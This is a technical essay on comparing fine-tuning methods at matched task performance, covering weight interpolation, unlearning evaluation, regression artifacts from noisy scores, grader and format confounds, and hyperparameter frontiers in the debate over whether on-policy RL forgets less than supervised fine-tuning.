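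A model can also have a good residual and still be worse than the alternative. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images and measured how consistently they recognised objects across neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on one such test, but the ResNet-50 versions scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the same network without the special training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the baseline predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues call the comparison with the original network relative robustness and want both figures to be positive. Similarly, a fine-tuned model may have forgotten less than expected for a score of 45% but still be no use to someone who needs 70%.

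### Mixing a finished model with its base

A finished model can also be brought down to a matching level without any checkpoints, by averaging its weights with those of the original:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

The mixture is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. To compare A and B at 70%, a researcher would try several values of α for each finished model, find where the mixture scores 70%, and measure forgetting there. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the technique as WiSE-FT to improve image classifiers on shifted data, and found that accuracy stayed high along the straight path between the two sets of weights.

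The right way to interpolate depends on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, α should multiply the whole addition γBA, because halving A and B separately would leave a quarter of it. With OFT, averaging the weights directly doesn't work, because the average of a rotation and no rotation is generally not a rotation. For example, averaging a vector with a copy of itself rotated by 90 degrees gives a vector only 71% as long. Huang and colleagues instead scale the matrix from which OFT builds its rotation, which makes the rotation smaller and preserves lengths.

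Even with ordinary weights, models along the path may perform poorly. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that α near 0.5 is usually close to the best choice after standard fine-tuning, but was not for models trained by the paper's own method. It suggests that these models may have left the region of low loss that most fine-tuned models share with the original. Testing several values of α shows whether the score changes smoothly along the path.

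Researchers have used mixing for matching mainly in unlearning, where the aim is to make a model lose particular knowledge and the side effect is losing other knowledge. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) faced the usual difficulty that neither method was better on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, removed more of the unwanted knowledge than a milder method called NPO, but NPO preserved more of everything else. Their scores before matching showed that gradient ascent seemed so thorough because it had wiped out the wanted knowledge along with the unwanted.

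Their remedy is to choose the largest α that keeps at least a share τ of the original score on the knowledge to be retained, and then to compare removal. The score, extraction strength, is 1 minus the smallest fraction of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) adopts this procedure, allowing a performance loss of 10% for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B.

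After matching, gradient ascent removed more of the unwanted text than NPO when Llama-2-7B had to forget 1% of the training data, but less when it had to forget 5%. In the 1% case, extraction strength on that text fell from 0.804 to 0.133 with gradient ascent and to 0.254 with NPO. In the 5% case, it fell from 0.774 to 0.703 with gradient ascent and to 0.110 with NPO. But the 5% runs were not closely matched. Retention was 0.778 for gradient ascent and 0.721 for NPO, so some of NPO's lead may come from retaining less.

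Wang and colleagues considered matching by changing the training settings instead, but rejected this because small changes altered the models abruptly, and even intensive tuning often missed the target retention. Mixing changed both scores smoothly, almost always in one direction, and needed no retraining. However, the comparison is then between mixed models, and a mixed model is not a substitute for an earlier checkpoint of the same run. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), RL that started from a mixed model reached higher accuracy with less data than RL that started from an early or a late SFT checkpoint.

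### Reading mixed models at fixed forgetting

In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (October 2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues used mixing to compare two ways of limiting forgetting. Both stop the weights from moving in some directions. Adam-NSCL, an existing method, blocks the same directions for every neuron in a layer, whereas in their own method the blocked directions for each neuron depend on the old text that activates it. They trained part of OPT-1.3b, an open model from Meta, on encyclopedia text for 128 steps with three seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of general text and learning as the fall in loss on held-out encyclopedia text, both in nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms).

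They mixed each finished model with the original at ten values of α from 0.4 to 1, and interpolated linearly to find how much it had learned at the point where forgetting returned to zero:

| Method | Directions blocked per neuron | Forgetting, finished | Learning, finished | Learning at zero forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0 | 0.2684 | 0.5878 | 0.5904 |
| Per neuron | 23.5 | 0.0339 | 0.6237 | 0.6289 |
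| Adam-NSCL | 24 | 0.0468 | 0.6252 | 0.6215 |
| Per neuron | 34.4 | 0.0238 | 0.6210 | 0.6262 |
| Adam-NSCL | 34 | 0.0462 | 0.6229 | 0.6178 |
| Adam-NSCL | 259.2 | 0.0227 | 0.6346 | 0.6337 |

With about 24 directions blocked, the finished models don't show which method is better, because Adam-NSCL learned slightly more but also forgot more. At checkpoints with zero forgetting, the per-neuron method learned more than Adam-NSCL, by 0.0074 nats with about 24 directions blocked and by 0.0084 nats with about 34. Both differences had the same sign in all three seeds, but each has p = 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The per-neuron method also has this advantage only when both methods block the same number of directions. With 259 directions blocked, Adam-NSCL learned 0.005 to 0.008 nats more than the two per-neuron versions (p = 0.19 and 0.09).

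The unblocked run shows how much the matching level can matter. At the end of training, it had forgotten eight times as much as the per-neuron run with 23.5 directions. But when Zhang and colleagues mixed it back until it had forgotten the same 0.034 nats, it had learned only 0.006 nats less than the finished per-neuron model. When they mixed both models back to zero forgetting, the gap in learning was 0.0385 nats. Mixing the unblocked model back to 0.034 nats of forgetting also increased its learning from 0.588 to about 0.618. Huang and colleagues describe the same overshoot in SFT, where training often continues past a better combination of new skill and old ability.

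Zhang and colleagues warn that their figures compare "trade-off curves, not deployable choices of α". They varied α on the same text they used for the final scores, so each model got the mixture that suited that text. A developer who wants a model with no forgetting has to pick α on one sample and check it on another, where the forgetting will probably not be exactly zero.

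## Checking that matched runs really match

Two checkpoints with the same score may still differ in true accuracy, or one may have trained far longer than the other. Such mismatches can produce a difference in side effects that is unrelated to the merits of the training regimes. Researchers can detect many of these mismatches from scores and outputs they already have.

### Scores that match by luck

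Suppose the checkpoints of regime F have a mean true accuracy of 60% and those of regime G 70%, where true accuracy means the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Within each regime, true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test adds noise with the same standard deviation. A researcher picks checkpoints from both regimes that scored 65%. Noise probably raised the scores of the chosen F checkpoints a little and lowered those of the G checkpoints.

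The size of the error follows from writing the observed score as X = T + E, where T is true accuracy and E is noise unrelated to it. The best straight-line prediction of T from X has slope Cov(T, X) / Var(X). This slope is the test's reliability:

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²) = 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5

The line passes through the regime's mean μ, so a checkpoint with observed score x has

expected true accuracy = μ + ρ(x − μ)

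Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes these regressed estimates to Kelley (1947). The formula gives 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 62.5% for F and 70 − 0.5 × 5 = 67.5% for G. The "matched" checkpoints therefore differ by 5 points, which is (1 − ρ) times the difference in means. If forgetting rises by half a point per point of accuracy under both regimes, G will appear to forget 2.5 points more than F, although they share a trade-off curve.

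Noise of 3 points is what a test of about 250 questions produces at 65% accuracy, since the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / n). Longer tests shrink the mismatch:

| Test questions | Noise (points) | Reliability | Mismatch between F and G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.6 |

Educational researchers have long known about this problem. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, simulated 105 children whose ability never changed between two tests. Among children with equal first scores, a trait associated with ability seemed to predict improvement in more than 98% of 1,000 simulated datasets. They also show that error-free scores combined with a real effect could produce equivalent data, so a researcher needs outside knowledge or a repeated measurement to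 tell a real effect from an artifact. Matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others, according to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*. For training runs, the risk is greatest when the regimes' checkpoints differ widely on average, as those of F and G do.

The direct check is to score the chosen checkpoints again on fresh questions, where F's will average about 62.5% and G's about 67.5%. This detects luck in the questions but not lucky seeds, such as those of regimes C and D, because those seeds produced models that really were better.

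Without fresh questions, a researcher can split the existing test. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) chose a checkpoint using one half of a test, compared its lead over the final checkpoint on both halves, and averaged over 200 random splits. To check a matched comparison in a similar way, a researcher can pick checkpoints that score 65% on one half and measure how far apart the regimes score on the other. Scores on half a test are noisier than scores on the whole, so this somewhat overstates the mismatch.

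Using every seed's checkpoint from the step at which the average score reaches 65% is safer than correcting the scores with the formula, because the corrected scores depend on which group's mean the researcher uses. Brennan points out that an examinee has one regressed score for each group they belong to.

The top of the common range needs the same care, because it depends on each run's best score. As *BRIDGE* (2026) explains for model selection, the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. Yet in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on about 310 validation examples gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35).

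Scores also fluctuate because the weights keep changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They also found that averaging over neighbouring checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable.

### Scores that have stopped rising

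Once accuracy has levelled off, two runs can have the same score after very different amounts of training, because further training can change how much probability the model gives each answer without changing whether the answer is right. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of only ten sentences, the last epochs of LoRA training lowered the loss by a further 8 to 12% without changing how the model ranked the answers.

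Side effects can keep changing during this time. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with LoRA for five epochs and sent each checkpoint 1,840 unsafe requests. Accuracy rose quickly on two easy tasks, ARC (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Across the tasks, harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. In some other experiments, misalignment keeps growing after the task score has levelled off.

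Scores on the training examples are even less suitable for matching. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy on the single training problem levelled off before step 100, but accuracy on test problems kept improving. The model overfitted only after 1,400 steps when trained on one problem and 1,800 when trained on another. Matching on training accuracy could therefore pair a model from step 100 with one from step 1,000.

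To detect saturation, a researcher can list every checkpoint within the tolerance and see how much their side effects vary, as they do in regime A between 76% and 78%. The simplest remedy is to match at a lower level, where accuracy is still rising. If that isn't possible, the researcher can use the first checkpoint in each run that reaches the level. Noise tends to make runs appear to reach it too early, particularly when checkpoints are frequent, so the researcher also needs to confirm that checkpoint's score on fresh questions.

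A finer metric, such as loss on held-out answers, can separate checkpoints with equal accuracy. Heineman and colleagues found that perplexity, a function of the loss, gave more reliable model comparisons than accuracy. But held-out loss can rise during training. *TrialJev* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. In most of its larger runs, loss on the development set was lowest at step 400 and then rose while accuracy stayed similar, perhaps because the models became overconfident. The same loss can then occur twice in one run, once as the loss falls and again as it rises.

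The model with the lowest loss may not be the best one either. Checkpoints that Chang and colleagues selected by validation loss were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final ones. Held-out loss is therefore more useful for checking an accuracy match than for replacing it, and it is useful only when the regimes share a training objective.

### Equal scores from different skills

A model can raise its score by learning the task or by learning to write its answers where the scoring program looks for them. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the improvement from RL came from the latter. The models had trained on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics, and Lyu tested them on multiple-choice questions from other fields.

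On one question, the original Qwen2.5-7B ended with a sentence saying the answer was B, while the RL-trained version put the letter B inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marked the first wrong and the second right. Over 500 science questions, the gain from RL was 30.6 points with this program, but only 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that also reads answers stated in the text.

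Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each an original and its RL-trained version. Programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points, while the program that reads both forms measured 4.0, so 82% of the gain came from format (95% interval 77% to 87%). When language models read the answers independently, the share was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu also chose the prompts and which program to use for each test, so the 82% does not describe the gains that the developers published.

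Models may also need much less training to learn the format than to become competent at the task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting changed first. About 86% of the amplification of the internal features it tracked was complete within 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. A regime that reaches 70% mainly by teaching the format may therefore have few side effects simply because it involved little training.

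Rescoring the stored outputs with a second program reveals the problem without retraining. Another check is a control run that rewards only format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) included one when it tested an RL method that rewards a model's confidence. The method generally did better than the format reward, but in some cases it did no better or slightly worse.

Even without format effects, two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares a Phi model with a DeepSeek model on 5,761 questions. They answered 3,253 and 3,239 correctly, but on 2,158 questions (37%) only one of them was right. If their correct answers were independent, that figure would be 49%. Two fine-tuned versions of one model would probably differ on fewer questions, and a table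 of which questions each answers correctly shows how many.

The questions may also differ in difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% but received different ability estimates, because the method gives more credit for harder questions. Ranking models by estimated ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of them by more than ten places on a mathematics test and 31% on a common-sense test.

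Whether two runs match depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who cares only about average accuracy can treat two models with the same average as equal. A researcher who claims that two regimes taught the same skill needs a second metric. Metrics often disagree; for example, two coding benchmarks can rank the same adapters differently. Lyu found that when different programs scored identical outputs, the largest and smallest reported gains were typically 15 points apart. If two runs match on one metric but not on another, the researcher should report the comparison of side effects under both.

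### No common range

Some methods that forget less also learn less of the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, three such methods (STM, DFT and TALR) preserved old abilities better than ordinary SFT in some settings but reached much lower accuracy on the new task. The paper's own method, FINCH, is easier to judge because on Qwen3-4B it scored 83.3% on the new task, comparable to SFT. Its average performance on older abilities rose by 0.1 points, while SFT's fell by 9.6.

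SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to preserve safety behaviour, often falls in the harder category. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 47.4% on a science task and answered 8.3% of unsafe requests harmfully. The best LoRA version scored 55.4%, with 10.8% harmful answers. The 2.5-point difference in harmful answers could come from the adjustment or from the 8-point difference in accuracy. A LoRA checkpoint at about 47% would help to separate these explanations, but no SafeLoRA checkpoint in the experiment reached 55%, so the methods can't be compared at that level. With Qwen-3-4B on school mathematics, SafeLoRA was both more accurate (79.1% against 72.8%) and less harmful (6.9% against 8.5%), so its advantage there did not depend on a match.

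Extending a curve beyond its last checkpoint is not a substitute for training the model further. Between 60% and 70% accuracy, regime A's forgetting rises from 2 points to 4. Extending that line to 78% gives 5.6 points, but the measured value is 14.

Before concluding that a regime cannot reach a performance level, the researcher should try training for longer or at another learning rate. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, restarting RL from an apparent plateau and continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy, measured without regard to formatting, from 30.0% to 40.8%. If the scores still do not overlap, the failure to reach the level is worth reporting. If they overlap only near the original model's score, comparing side effects there is not very informative, because neither regime has had much chance to cause any.

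### Side-effect scores that depend on how the model writes

A correct match on the task is of little use if the side-effect measure responds to something else that fine-tuning changed. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that Qwen-3-4B, after training on ARC, scored 86.9% with LoRA and 85.9% with SafeLoRA. Despite this close match, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 48.7% of the LoRA model's answers to unsafe requests as harmful and only 5.8% of the SafeLoRA model's.

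Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some models answered the unsafe requests this way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe. SafeLoRA reduced incoherent answers as well as harm scores, so some of the 43-point difference may reflect how often each model produced a proper sentence.

Another grader could make the opposite error. The scoring instructions in *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful RL fine-tuning, assign a harm score of 0 to incoherent answers and a low score to short ones, so a model that replies "B" to every request would look very safe.

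Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers under a separate language model, since high values suggest incoherent text. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. Dropping the incoherent answers selects on something the training regime itself affects, so it is better to report, as shares of all requests, how many answers were incoherent and how many were both coherent and harmful.

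Repeated sampling also matters, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) evaluated one model five times at each epoch and argues for repeated safety evaluations.

Measures of forgetting have a similar weakness, because a model may fail to produce knowledge it still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. To check whether the model had lost the knowledge, the researchers trained it briefly on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. They concluded that lost knowledge did not cause most of the drop.

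Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that such a loss can partly reverse during the same fine-tuning. They taught a small model invented biographies and then trained it only on new ones. Under some conditions, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned and then slowly declined. Early training on the new biographies had shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which made the facts inaccessible without erasing them. The shift receded once the model had learned the new facts, while damage to individual old facts accumulated.

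The recovery depended on how well the model had learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. At equal steps, one training regime could be in its collapse while another had already recovered. Matching on task performance makes this less likely, but a single performance level can still fall within the collapse, so the researcher needs measurements from before and after the collapse. Briefly retraining the model on old examples would then help to show whether it has lost the old knowledge or just can't access it, though a user who asks about an old fact gets a wrong answer in both cases.

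### Choosing the match after seeing the results

A researcher who has seen the results can choose the task metric and tolerance, as well as the matching level, to favour one regime. Five levels, two task metrics and three tolerances give 30 possible comparisons. If these were independent and the regimes did not differ, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about 79% of the time. Matches at neighbouring levels share much of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above the nominal 5%.

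The result of a comparison can also depend on how side effects are measured. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it was less harmful than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another. The training settings chosen to represent each method can also affect the result. According to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, some earlier studies of forgetting used a fixed recipe, and others chose the learning rate by performance on the new task.

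The researcher should decide in advance on the task metric, the matching levels, the tolerance, the scoring program, the side-effect tests and their grader, and how to handle a run that never reaches a level. For a replication on common-sense questions, Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at the test scores. They describe their earlier analyses of mathematics runs as post hoc.

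One result for the smallest model in *TrialJev* depended on the rule for selecting the checkpoint. The researchers kept the rule they had specified beforehand and did not score later checkpoints on the test set. For two larger runs, they tried another checkpoint after the main analysis, but labelled the scores as post hoc and did not use them for selection.

Fixed rules do not remove random error from the matched difference, and a level chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative. The paper should therefore show every run's full trade-off curve, with the planned levels marked, so readers can see whether the order of the regimes changes just above or below those levels.

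## Comparing whole hyperparameter sweeps: supervised fine-tuning and on-policy training

A trade-off curve from a single run describes a method at one choice of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that a researcher fixes before training. Another choice can give a very different result. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and measured its other abilities on five further tests. They ran SFT at two settings and GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, at one, with three seeds each:

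| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on MMLU (points) | Change in other abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 9.34 | −33.00 |
| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 12.13 | +0.55 |
| GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 11.95 | −1.22 |

A comparison that used only the higher SFT learning rate would have made RL appear to learn more and forget almost 32 points less, while one that used only the lower rate would have made the two methods hard to tell apart.

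Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training protects a model from forgetting, and the dispute centres on hyperparameters. Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that on-policy training does protect it, and *Retaining by Doing* (ICML 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes little forgetting when researchers tune its hyperparameters with forgetting in mind.

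### Building a frontier

A hyperparameter sweep trains a model at every setting on a list, called the grid. The frontier is what remains after discarding every setting that another one beats. A setting drops out if some other setting scores at least as high on the task and forgets no more, and does strictly better on one of the two. In this invented sweep, the original model scores 50%:

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Task accuracy | Forgetting | On the frontier? |
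|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 66 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 71 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 70 | 5 | no |
| 6 | 72 | 9 | yes |
| 10 | 69 | 14 | no |

To make a matched comparison at accuracy s, a researcher takes the least forgetting among all settings that score at least s:

F(s) = min { fᵢ : sᵢ ≥ s }

Here F(70) is 3 points, from the run with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The researcher then does the same for the other method. As with training curves, the comparison only works at accuracies that both methods reach. Interpolating between two points on the frontier is riskier than interpolating between checkpoints, because no run passes through the models in between.

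A frontier shows how a method performs when the person tuning it considers side effects. Someone tuning for accuracy alone would choose 6 × 10⁻⁵ in this sweep, which would add 1 point of accuracy and 6 points of forgetting.

### Noise and unequal search effort

Because the frontier keeps the best results, it tends to include lucky ones. Suppose that every setting of two methods has a true task score of 70% and true forgetting of 5 points, and that seeds and test noise together give measured forgetting a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of 10 measurements is on average 1.5 points too low, and the lowest of 80 is 2.4 points too low. A researcher who tried 10 settings of one method and 80 of the other would report about 3.5 points of forgetting for the first and 2.6 for the second, although the methods are identical.

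Averaging three seeds per setting reduces this false difference from 0.9 to about 0.5 points. Retraining the frontier settings with new seeds and reporting only the new results removes it. If the noise comes mainly from the test questions, the researcher also needs new questions.

A larger grid also has a real advantage, because it is more likely to contain a good setting. Giving each method the same number of settings is one way to make the search fair, but it can work poorly when one method has more hyperparameters or needs more compute per run. Giving each method the same total compute would be fairer for a developer with a fixed budget. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid before drawing conclusions.

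### The frontiers in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions, and choosing the right calls to software tools. They measured forgetting on six tests covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

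In the language-model experiments, the RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. SFT needs worked answers. For mathematics and chemistry, the researchers took these from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) and kept only those that reached the correct result.

The language-model grids were very unequal in size. The listed SFT grid has 80 combinations, from five learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, one or two epochs and four batch sizes. The listed RL grid has 10, from five learning rates and one or two rounds of updates per batch of generated answers. As in the example above, which uses the same grid sizes, any bias from search effort should favour SFT, so it cannot explain a lead for RL. However, because the RL grid is small, a few models determine the shape of RL's curve.

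To draw each curve, they fitted an exponential function to the models within 2 accuracy points of the frontier. Including models near the frontier, rather than only those on it, makes the curve depend less on any one model that did well by chance. But the filter still selects models by their results, and an exponential can smooth over a sudden bend.

As accuracy on the new task rose, the older abilities of models trained with RL stayed nearly unchanged, while those of models trained with SFT declined. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of older abilities. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their older abilities at moderate accuracy, then lost them quickly as accuracy approached its highest values. RL's advantage on these two tasks therefore depends on the accuracy at which the runs are matched.

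Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's outputs, measured by the forward KL divergence on the new task. On ParityMNIST, a handwritten-digit task, they trained about 500 models per method, counting intermediate checkpoints. Models from both methods fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL, and a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. In the language models, the figure was 71%. They attribute the remainder to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, though a difference between the methods that KL doesn't capture could also contribute.

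They also changed the training labels to test whether KL causes forgetting, which a good fit alone does not show. If KL determines forgetting, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its labels require the smallest possible change in outputs. They calculated these "oracle" labels for every digit by dividing the probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the original model did. In the earlier example, where the model gave 0.40 to each of two right answers and 0.20 to a wrong one, each right answer would get 0.50.

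SFT on the oracle labels kept more of the older ability than RL did at the same accuracy. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and the older ability. So on ParityMNIST, the answers a network learns to give matter more for keeping the older ability than the training algorithm does. The language-model experiments don't include an oracle test, because a language model has far too many correct answers to calculate the oracle labels.

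On-policy training tends to find such solutions because it starts from what the model already does. With a reward of 1 or 0, RL strengthens correct answers roughly in proportion to how often the model gives them, so two equally common right answers tend to stay equally common. If SFT demonstrations always give one of these answers, the model learns to stop giving the other. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL converges to the perfect policy closest to the original in reverse KL. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions.

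They also tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the chemistry task, they compared four training objectives. Two were on-policy and two used fixed data, and one of each pair learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy objectives led to less forgetting than either fixed-data objective, so learning from wrong answers does not explain why RL forgets less.

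### The evidence in *Retaining by Doing*

*Retaining by Doing* covers more models but compares the methods at far fewer settings. Its main experiments use four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. Each learned one of three tasks: following detailed instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). Forgetting is the average drop on the other tasks, together with a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers for SFT came from Llama-3.3-70B. Besides GRPO, the researchers ran REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm. For the two larger models, the results in points are:

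| Model and task | SFT: gain / forgetting | REINFORCE: gain / forgetting | GRPO: gain / forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
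| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

In three of the six rows (MMLU on Llama, and Countdown on both models), GRPO gained more than SFT and also forgot less, so learning less cannot explain its lower forgetting there. In the other three, SFT gained more, by 1.0 to 7.2 points, so some of its extra forgetting may come from having learned more. REINFORCE forgot little but learned less than GRPO in every row, so its results are weaker evidence than GRPO's that on-policy data reduces forgetting.

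Stronger evidence comes from changing only the source of the SFT data. When the original model generated all the training answers in advance, SFT still caused a lot of forgetting. When the current model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, accuracy was comparable to or higher than with ordinary SFT, and the model forgot little or nothing. This version still uses the SFT loss, so its advantage must come from the fresher data and not from an RL algorithm.

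SFT's learning rate is a weak point in the comparison. The researchers compared rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for SFT on the model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same task performance even after 10 epochs instead of 2. The two rates differ by a factor of ten, and these runs don't show how SFT performs at rates between them.

The same gap appears in the paper's simulation, which represents a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. At a learning rate of 0.15, the SFT-like objective learned the new task, but its overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12. At 0.01, it failed to learn the task within the 1,000 steps allowed, while the RL-like objective learned it with little loss of overlap. The SFT-like objective might have done better at a rate between 0.01 and 0.15 than at either of those two rates.

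It is also unclear which learning rate produced the large losses on Llama 8B. The paper's appendix gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵, and Joshi and colleagues followed the script when they reran that baseline. Their SFT run at 1 × 10⁻⁵ showed no forgetting on MMLU, so a loss of 38.5 points at half that rate would be surprising. The script is therefore probably more reliable than the appendix.

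The correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* is weaker evidence against the KL explanation than it seems, because it pools 18 results from tasks with very different ranges of KL. KL reaches 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeds 62 on IFEval and MMLU. When calculated separately for each task from the same published results, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each task has only six results, so these correlations largely reflect SFT having higher KL and more forgetting than GRPO. Among the SFT variants, higher KL sometimes accompanies less forgetting. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model's forgetting was 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 when it trained on its own answers, and 28.9 points at a KL of 48.4 when it trained on the larger model's.

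### Learning rate as a cause of forgetting

A higher learning rate could increase forgetting simply by making the model learn more. Comparing models at the same training loss tests this explanation. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) makes this comparison for SFT at a range of learning rates, using four 1-billion-parameter models and a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The researchers held the rate constant after a short warm-up so that the schedule wouldn't confound the comparison. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates forgot more, scoring lower on six tests of general ability.

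They trace this to the shape of the loss. Along a single update, the change in the model's internal representations grows roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of size α lowers the loss by α − α²/2 and shifts the representations by α. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. If repeated steps of the same size have the same effect, lowering the loss by 0.9 takes either five steps of 0.2, which shift the representations by 1.0 in total, or 1.8 steps of 1, which shift them by 1.8, almost twice as much.

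This comparison matches runs on training loss, which may differ from performance on held-out questions, as in any SFT run. But *Forgetting in Language Models* found the same pattern in much smaller models that reached the same fine-tuning loss with different learning rates. Together, the two studies support a causal role for the learning rate, because researchers set it before training and changed little else.

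But a high learning rate does not always cause forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* also tested replay, which mixes text like the original training data into fine-tuning. A language model can generate such text itself, so replay doesn't require the original data. With replay, models trained quickly at high learning rates without the forgetting those rates otherwise caused.

Forgetting also depends on spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, but a model of the same size trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had to give up one for the other, even with replay. Capacity doesn't fully explain forgetting either, since Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting at high learning rates even in a 14-billion-parameter model.

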